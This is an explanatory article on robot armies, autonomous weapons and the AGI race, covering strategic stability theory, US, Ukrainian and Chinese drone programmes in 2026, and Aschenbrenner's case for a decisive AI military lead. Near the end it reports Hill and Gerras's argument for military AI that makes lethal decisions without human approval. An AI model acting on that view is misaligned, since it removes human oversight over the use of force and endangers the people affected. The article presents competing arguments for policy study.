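# Robot armies and the AGI race: what autonomous military AI would mean for strategic stability

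## What a robot army is, and what strategic stability means

In the debate over advanced AI, a robot army is a large force of uncrewed weapons that AI operates, with few or no human soldiers. In stronger versions, AI also commands the force and runs the factories that build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described an influential version in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He listed "roboarmies and autonomous drone swarms" among the products of superintelligence and argued that a lead of a year or two in that technology could give a state a decisive military advantage. No military has such a force in 2026, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to begin operating by October 2027.

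The scenario uses several terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) worked without a common one in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but their editors noted that most versions included human-level performance on valuable tasks, a general scope and some degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its designers or legitimate users intend. Neither AGI nor superintelligence needs a body by definition, so an AGI might plan a military campaign and still need human soldiers to carry it out. Aschenbrenner treats robotics as a further problem to solve.

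### Four things called a robot army

The phrase "robot army" covers four separate developments, and a state could have any one of them without the rest. The most familiar is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It requires neither AGI nor a robot factory. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself. It arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Human engineers designed the Harpy, and human officers choose where to send it.

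In AI command of a force, software plans operations, assigns units to tasks and, at the extreme, issues the orders. This is separate from whether the units are robots, since software could command an army of conscripts and a human general could command ten thousand autonomous drones. Most discussion of machine speed in war concerns weapons, but *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the same pressure for speed could also affect command, through algorithms that militaries introduce as mere decision aids. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan and execute multi-step actions and propose options to commanders.

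Aschenbrenner's argument relies most on AI-run military research, in which billions of automated scientists and engineers would get through decades of weapons development in a few years. Robots are only one possible product of this research. He also expects superhuman hacking, far better missile defence and new weapons of mass destruction, and human crews could operate much of that.

Finally, in robot-run arms production, robots build weapons, factories and more robots. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The same factories could also make artillery shells for human gunners. By contrast, a state with AI-run research and ordinary factories would have excellent weapon designs but could make few copies of them.

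Claims about robot armies differ in which of these four things they depend on. A warning that machines will misread a crisis is about weapons and command. A prediction that one state will outproduce all others is about factories, so it would hold even if a person approved every shot. A government that renounced autonomous weapons could still pursue the other three.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

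Militaries usually describe a weapon's autonomy by the part a person plays in each attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only interrupt it. With a human out of the loop, a person activates the weapon and takes no further part. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The United States, however, sets out detailed categories in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service roughly matches those categories to the three terms above as follows.

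| Common phrase | Pentagon category | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the individual target, or the specific group of targets, that the weapon may attack |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Monitors the weapon and can stop an attack |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon and takes no further part |

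The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they can fire without anyone's consent. For all of these categories it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means human judgment about where, when and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text contains no such rule. It allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in mid-2026.

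Some warships have defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Such a system is an autonomous weapon because nobody approves each shot, and the human is on the loop because the crew can switch it off. The department exempts this kind of local defence from its special review, provided that the weapon fires at equipment and not at people. But an attack may leave the crew only seconds to react, in which case being able to switch the system off gives them little control.

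Suppose a person steers a drone toward a parked bomber, marks the bomber on a screen and then loses the radio link, and the drone finishes the attack alone. The department would call this drone semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target and the software only homes in on it. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, came closer to being autonomous. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and could identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision. A drone that ranks aircraft within a group a person has chosen is still semi-autonomous, but one that attacked aircraft outside that group would not be.

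The drone also shows that the loop terms, which describe who chose the target, are a poor measure of control. It has a human in the loop, but nobody can call it back once the signal fails, whereas the warship's crew are only on the loop and can still turn their guns off.

A swarm with orders to destroy any tank of a certain model within a certain area is an autonomous weapon, because the department's glossary counts one particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. The human is on the loop if an operator can watch the swarm and halt it, and out of the loop otherwise. Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade launches its swarm at one formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking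 the group that the commander selected, even though the weapon has not changed since launch.

So whether a weapon belongs in this category depends at least as much on how a military uses it as on the weapon itself. The US company Anduril makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. A rival who counted these drones would learn little about how they would behave in a war, and could not rule out that a new order or new software would remove the operator overnight. CNAS argues more generally that governments may find it harder to judge one another's strength as military capability moves into software.

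### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build more weapons (arms-race stability). The idea comes from Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons, and people have never used the term consistently. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three usages, of which this is the narrowest. The others extend the term to the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, or even to peaceful and harmonious relations in general. The narrow sense has some official standing because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 that stability meant the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Trenin, 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*). In the AGI debate, writers often use "stability" more loosely to mean the avoidance of conflict between states.

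The economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning behind crisis stability in 1960. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, striking first may give an advantage. Each government knows this, and knows that the other knows it. Two states that both want peace might then go to war because each fears that the other is about to attack.

A simplified calculation shows how the incentive to strike first depends on how many of the rival's weapons would survive. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is about to attack at *p*. It would lose *S* if the rival struck first, and *F* if it struck first itself, since the rival's surviving weapons would hit back. It would lose nothing by waiting if the rival was not going to attack. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *S*, so striking first looks better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If a first strike would destroy most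 of the rival's arsenal, so that *F* is only a tenth of *S*, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough. If nearly the whole arsenal would survive, *F* is close to *S*, and the government would have to be almost certain of attack before striking made sense. Because the rival is making the same calculation, anything that lowers the threshold on one side also gives the other side more cause for suspicion.

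A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, keeps that threshold high. States get it by making their weapons hard to find or hard to destroy. Acton noted in 2013 that every nuclear-armed state had missiles on road vehicles, submarines, or both. Two things threaten this capability: counterforce, meaning attack on an enemy's weapons and above all its nuclear forces, and missile defence. Cameron (2025) explains that arms-control theorists wanted limits on both because a defence too thin to stop a full attack might still absorb the "ragged" retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its missiles. A state with good counterforce weapons and a modest missile defence might therefore think it could strike first and escape serious retaliation. On this reasoning, both countries are safer when both remain vulnerable. *Strategic Stability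 and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, says this idea arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the 1972 US-Soviet treaty that restricted missile defences.

The same fear can undermine arms-race stability over a longer period. Acton sorts a worried state's possible responses by how long they take. Within minutes or days it can use its weapons. Within hours or days it can put them on alert, as China did in October 1969, when its defence minister feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Over months it can move existing missiles, and over years it can build new ones. Alerts and deployments meant as protection also create dangers. Dispersing mobile missiles, for example, makes them harder to hit, but it also looks like preparation for war and raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

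In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another less safe and lead it to respond in kind, so both may end up worse off than if neither had acted. This can happen even when neither has aggressive aims. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. In Acton's account, fear of such a strike was part of the reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The dilemma is worst when a state cannot tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive or offensive, and this would be hard to tell with a robot force that could either guard a border or cross it.

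All of this applies to non-nuclear weapons too. Acton argues that an account of stability must now include any conventional weapon that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them. An unarmed drone that can track missile submarines would arguably count too, because finding the submarines is the hard part of destroying them.

Critics have long objected that the theory puts too much weight on hardware. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter complained in 1988 that it treats fear of attack as the main reason countries attack each other, when the usual causes of war are political. Acton agrees about the causes but denies that this undermines the theory. Its claim is only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pushed to use nuclear weapons by the fear that someone else is about to. That reply seems right, but it limits the theory's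 scope, since a balance of forces can be stable in this sense even when political relations are terrible. The concept may also not carry over well to other countries. Many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of its meaning, and doubt that the classic version fits a relationship as unequal as that between China and the United States.

Governments do not always want stability. Schelling, its leading theorist, advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis to plan for limited nuclear strikes meant to frighten the Soviet leadership into backing down. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces this tension to the American promise to defend distant allies against stronger conventional forces, since nuclear threats are less useful for that purpose if the United States accepts mutual vulnerability. Aschenbrenner goes further. He calls for the United States and its allies to reach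 superintelligence first and hold a healthy lead, which he predicts would be decisive even against a rival's nuclear deterrent. If he is right, the policy would end the mutual vulnerability on which strategic stability rests.

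## How far militaries have automated by the end of 2026

Armies now use millions of uncrewed weapons, but people still fly most of them and choose most of their targets. In command, officers use AI to sort information and draft plans. No state is known to have AI-run weapons research or robot-run arms production of the kind Aschenbrenner describes.

### American money and commands

The American plans are the easiest to follow because most of the budget is public. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests uncrewed systems and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026), so the request was about 240 times as large.

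*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a $53.6 billion request for an initiative called Drone Dominance, which seems to be nearly all of the group's money. Less than a third of the request, $16.9 billion, would buy drones and other uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion is for defending against enemy drones, $13.5 billion is for supplying forces under attack, and $4.3 billion is for staff and institutions. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent, is for "collaborative autonomy", software that lets machines work together, although a robot army would depend on it more than on anything else in the request.

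Congress has so far offered a small part of the request. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that more than $53 billion of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted to use reconciliation for a one-time package of $350 billion. By November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was saying that a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The ordinary spending bills contain much less for the group (House Appropriations Committee, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, 2026; Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

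| Stage | Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million |
| Pentagon request for fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| House appropriators' bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate appropriators' bill, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion |

Either bill would still multiply the group's budget several times over. The senators objected more to the method of payment than to drones. They argue in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies will not invest in research and factories without steady yearly orders, which one-time money cannot provide. They add that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation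 fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the new package fails.

The Pentagon is also reorganising. In April 2026, U.S. Southern Command announced a unit to operate autonomous, semi-autonomous and other uncrewed systems in Latin America and the Caribbean (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Its stated tasks include disrupting drug cartels and responding to natural disasters, which are very different from fighting a major power. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a much larger Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military, under a four-star officer. It would both buy and operate drones, so that soldiers and engineers could change designs quickly.

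That command does not fully exist yet. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon needs legislation to establish it and aims to do so by 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it in the meantime. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) notes that the start-up money was also supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill. Hegseth has also told the services to create new job specialties and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, so at least for now, automating the force involves recruiting and training soldiers for new roles.

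Hegseth told an Army conference in October that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and with millions later. These are drones that destroy themselves by hitting their targets. The figure is a forecast by an official who was asking for money, and it doesn't show how many of the drones can choose their own targets.

Humanoid soldiers have received little funding relative to the attention they get. The San Francisco company Foundation has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop them, less than 0.05 per cent of what the Pentagon requested for the autonomous warfare group. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Foundation has put about ten robots into use. They can carry up to 80 pounds, and the company's chief executive says they have moved objects in Ukraine, but they do not appear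 close to fighting on their own. The Army also chose five winners in a humanoid competition in September. One of them, a robot named Alex, has ballistic protection and combines AI with human control, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules would allow a much more autonomous force than it has, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. Apart from human judgment and senior review, most of the directive's requirements concern testing and design. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask its operator for instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch it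 off.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous drone that loses its radio link, for example because of jamming, must not choose a target that no authorised person has selected. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, so the directive would probably slow a large autonomous force more in peacetime than in war.

President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in mid-2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports, according to Inside Unmanned Systems'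 *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill would also allow, but not require, the new four-star command.

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, so software that only recommends a target to an officer falls largely outside it. A House amendment would require a policy for AI that supports planning, finds targets or suggests how to attack them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that the military needs a law on such software because its own policies are not enough. Paul Scharre of CNAS agrees but wants a loose framework that leaves room for the technology to change, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports. The two chambers published new versions of the defence bill on 8 December and still had differences to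 resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia have far more experience of mass drone warfare than the United States. In June 2024 Ukraine became the first country to set up a separate military branch for uncrewed systems, and Russia followed in November 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. President Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. These are wartime government figures, and they count cheap single-flight quadcopters together with larger aircraft.

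Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets, and that drones worked best when used with artillery.

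In a typical drone attack, little is autonomous. A pilot wearing video goggles steers the drone by radio from a few kilometres behind the front, usually with at least one other person helping, and the crew flies one drone at a time. The end of the flight is the hardest part, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone drops toward its target, and jammers near the target drown it out. Some drones are therefore semi-autonomous. After the pilot marks a vehicle, software on the drone locks on to its image and steers the drone through the last few hundred metres.

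Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If that holds across the front, an army could destroy the same number of targets with about a quarter of the drones. This would require neither AGI nor machines that choose whom to attack.

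Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them, so radio jammers cannot interrupt the signal. The fibre limits range and can snag or break, but it lets a person control the drone until impact.

Ukrainian units have occasionally attacked without infantry. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade sent dozens of ground robots and drones against Russian positions near Kharkiv. This is probably the closest thing so far to a robot army in the popular sense, but people steered the machines from out of sight. The attack was local, and both armies still need infantry to hold ground.

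Military autonomy will probably increase. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) describes interviews in which David Petraeus, a retired US general and former head of the CIA, said he expected Ukraine to increasingly use autonomous systems by the end of 2026, which would reduce the need for pilots. The number of pilots per hundred drones would be a better measure of progress toward a robot army than the number of drones, but neither side publishes it.

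### China's plans and factories

China's programmes are harder to judge because Beijing publishes far less about its weapons spending, and its army has not fought a major war since 1979. Its doctrine is clearer. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as a coming form of war, and Chinese military writers use the related term "intelligentised warfare" for conflict in which AI is used throughout sensing, decisions and weapons. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes against them. Chinese doctrine emphasises AI command at least as much as robots.

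The hardware exists at least as prototypes. Beijing's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged ground robots. A parade is weak evidence of autonomy, since spectators cannot tell whether an aircraft would fly itself in battle or need a remote pilot. China has also looked into using humanoid robots alongside troops for reconnaissance, supply and clearing buildings, according to TechSpot's report on the new American command. This work is at roughly the same exploratory stage as the US Army's competition.

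China's clearest advantage is manufacturing. Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones, and the country installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Ukraine's drone makers have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, even though Beijing is friendly with Moscow. In a long war, a country that makes both drones and their parts could replace its losses faster than one that must import them, but it would still do so with human workers and ordinary factories.

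### Language models in planning and targeting

Militaries have adopted AI faster in headquarters than in weapons. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $58.5 billion for AI and for a project to link sensors and commanders across the services. Maven, an older system, uses AI to pick out possible targets in images and shows them to officers alongside other data. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, the comparison came from exercises, and much of Maven's work is image recognition.

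Language models are useful for the written work around such systems, including summarising intelligence reports, comparing courses of action and drafting orders. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help headquarters plan operations and test the plans in simulations. The Senate committee's June bill would direct the Pentagon to build a department-wide system for AI agents. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, including members of the Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. ChatBIT was a research project, and nothing in the report showed Chinese commanders using it.

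Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says AI sifts large amounts of data for his forces but humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He has not described in detail how they use it. The Pentagon is removing Anthropic's models after the company sought to restrict their use with autonomous weapons.

Faulty intelligence can mislead the people who make military decisions. TechSpot's article on the new command describes an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly identified a Chinese vessel's cargo as material for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials examined the report and found the error only after American forces had begun preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. A rule about who may fire a weapon would not have helped much, because the mistake came several steps earlier, when someone accepted the report as a reason to send the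 forces.

Petraeus expects the role of such software to grow quickly, with "agentic AI staff officers" by 2030 and a central system that collects data from autonomous sensors and directs weapons with little or no human involvement. That would be full AI command, but he says the United States has yet to make some of the institutional changes it would require.

### What no state has yet

Only one of the four kinds of robot army, autonomous weapons, clearly exists. The weapons that choose their own targets are mostly specialised systems, such as ship defences and radar-hunting drones. No state is known to have a large force that can search a battlefield for varied targets, coordinate its own attacks and operate for weeks without human pilots.

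AI does only staff work in military command. An officer can ask software for a plan, but no government has said that it lets software issue orders to a whole force. Automated weapons research is harder for outsiders to rule out because it could take place in a data centre, but no state has shown anything close to decades of weapons development in a few years. Robot-run arms production is the furthest away. Industrial robots weld and assemble parts in many factories, but people still design the production lines, repair the machines, supply the materials and assemble many drones by hand.

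Better AI would help these forces more with jamming and lost signals than with reliability, because a drone that can navigate and recognise targets by itself depends less on outside signals. An enemy will still use smoke, decoys and camouflage that the software has never seen, and one error repeated across ten thousand identical drones could be much worse than one pilot's mistake. Drones in a swarm also need to exchange information, so an enemy who cannot jam their links to pilots may still disrupt the links between them.

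Batteries limit what small drones and robots can do, however well they are piloted. A small quadcopter carrying explosives can typically fly for well under an hour, and most humanoid robots work for a few hours at most between charges. A bigger battery adds weight and leaves less room for a weapon or supplies. Larger aircraft with engines stay up far longer, but they cost more and are easier to shoot down. The United States reportedly lost about $1 billion worth of Reaper drones in its 2026 campaign against Iran, and the Pentagon now wants cheaper aircraft that it can afford to lose.

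Procurement also limits automation, because militaries cannot field drones until legislators fund them, however capable the software is. The Pentagon began fiscal 2027 on a stopgap budget that delayed more than 150 new military programmes, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

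## The argument that states will need robot armies

The case for building a robot army is mostly an argument about falling behind. Aschenbrenner supplies much of it in *Situational Awareness*, and writers at American military colleges have added a claim about speed in battle. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AGI will compress decades of military research into a few years.
2. A lead of that size is decisive in war.
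3. Machines that fight faster and in greater numbers will beat forces that keep humans in the loop.
4. Rival states will build such machines.
5. So a state that wants to stay independent must build them too.

A reader can accept the conclusion in the last line without accepting everything above it. Aschenbrenner worries that a rival's weapons would be decades more advanced. But even if AGI never sped up research, a rival might have ordinary drones that were too fast and numerous for human officers to keep up with.

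### AGI will compress decades of military research into years

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military progress of the twentieth century compressed into under ten years. An army would go from horses, rifles and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. The automated researchers behind these advances could also improve AI itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains how this could widen a small lead. The first group to automate AI research gets better AI, which does the next round of research faster.

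Research is only part of getting a new weapon into service, though. Suppose a weapon takes five years of research and design, then ten years of testing, factory building, production and training. If AI makes the research and design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon still takes ten and a half years. If the work that doesn't speed up took a fraction *f* of the original time, the whole process can't become more than 1/*f* times faster. A century of progress therefore can't happen in a decade if more than a tenth of that century's work, measured by time, stays at its old pace.

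The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects much of the process of building military power to stay slow even with AGI. AGI might produce a brilliant idea for drone swarms, but people would still have to turn it into factories and production lines, and a military would then have to learn to use the product. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't share all they know. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can remove such conflicts. He cites Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions. Testing is also difficult because nobody can rehearse a war between major powers under real conditions, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day.

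Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that adoption by militaries is the biggest barrier to highly automated war. Officers have to imagine a new way of fighting, new companies have to get through the purchasing rules, and units have to experiment to learn what the equipment is good for. Professional identity also slows adoption. The US Air Force and Army flew basically the same drones from the same manufacturer. The Air Force assigned them to pilots, who wore flight suits in cockpits on the ground, while the Army used enlisted operators and adopted automatic take-off and landing sooner. But the Army also sent its operators overseas, although they could have done the job from the United States.

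In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a former Army aviation officer expects these barriers to be especially hard to overcome for physical autonomous systems. AI for intelligence analysis and decision support is already spreading more easily.

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argues that whether a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it, according to a review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The inventor does not always benefit most. His *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it used carriers mainly to help battleships find targets. The American and Japanese navies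 used them as mobile airfields and overtook it. Horowitz thinks that replacing expensive crewed fighters with cheap swarms would be similarly disruptive for the United States.

An advocate can reply that AGI would also speed up these other stages by running simulated tests, designing the production lines and training the operators, and that robots would not resist change to protect their careers. Horowitz limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and says that a general system could give its first owner a substantial advantage. Scharre forecast in late 2025 that machine-speed war might take several decades to arrive, but it may come sooner because a government that fears defeat can reorganise quickly.

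Still, the objection about delays seems strong for hardware, at least in the first years after AGI. It is much weaker for hacking, because a state can use new software within hours of writing it. Delays also affect every state, so the state with the shortest delays may gain the most, even if another reached AGI first.

### A lead of that size is decisive

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker facing dug-in defenders would normally want three to five times as many soldiers as they have.

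Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technology. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, none of them miraculous. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

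Some writers expect an even greater mismatch. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many thousands of Indigenous allies and smallpox also helped the Spanish win.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, offers a different explanation of the Gulf War's outcome. If better tanks had caused the result, troops with older tanks should have suffered more. But the US Marines fought mainly in 1960s-era tanks without thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost to a practice enemy with simulated versions of Iraq's T-72. Low Iraqi morale does not fully explain the result either, because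 about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back.

Biddle argues that advanced technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. His main case is the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry advanced through a sandstorm and wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which could not stop a shell and revealed their positions from thousands of metres away. Their forward observers also sent no warning, so many crews were probably outside their vehicles when the shooting started.

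The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and reran it, varying the weapons and the mistakes.

| American side | Iraqi side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, warning | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Good positions, no warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Good positions, warning | Almost 50 |
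| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, using the same technology with which they had won the real battle almost without loss. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. So the Gulf War does not show that a 20-year technological lead lets an army beat a competent defender with few losses.

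The simulation is less reassuring for defenders than this suggests. Against the full set of American technology, the Iraqis had to correct both mistakes, because correcting only one made almost no difference. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker, the fewer errors a defender can safely make, and a lead much bigger than the one in 1991 might require a standard that no real army could meet. He tested the Americans with less technology, but not with much more. AGI might also provide skill along with the weapons, by planning attacks and spotting the enemy's mistakes. However, a defender could learn to dig its tanks into the ground without the help of superintelligence.

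In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that even a perfect strategist could beat a capable enemy with few losses, because armies protect themselves by being unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, even the cleverest opponent will guess right only half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a huge gamble, since quicker French and British commanders could have cut off the advancing army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

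Leads also tend to shrink once a war begins. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jammers and simple nets. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States cannot expect the kind of long lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons, because cheap drones and AI are already spreading to smaller states and armed groups. This is good evidence about today's technology, though it may not apply to an AGI whose owner keeps it secret.

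Winning battles may not be enough to impose a new government on a country. Weisiger notes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. But even if a victor failed in the same way, the defeated state would still have lost its army and its capital.

### Machines will beat forces that keep humans in the loop

Hill and Gerras (2024), both professors at the US Army War College, argue for what they call "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions independently. They say that people get tired, forget things and panic, and that the whole range of human intelligence may be narrow compared with what machines could reach. In a fast and complicated war, they argue, officers who had to approve each decision would become a bottleneck. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If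 the human is in the loop, you will lose." Officers trying to keep up would also take risky shortcuts, undermining the AI they were supposed to supervise.

They also separate whether machines should make these decisions from whether machines can make them well, because finding the idea horrifying is not evidence that it would fail. They propose testing AI against the best human experts in simulated battles, and they accept that it might lose. But they think it would probably take decades of failure and hundreds of billions of dollars to show that AI will always lose.

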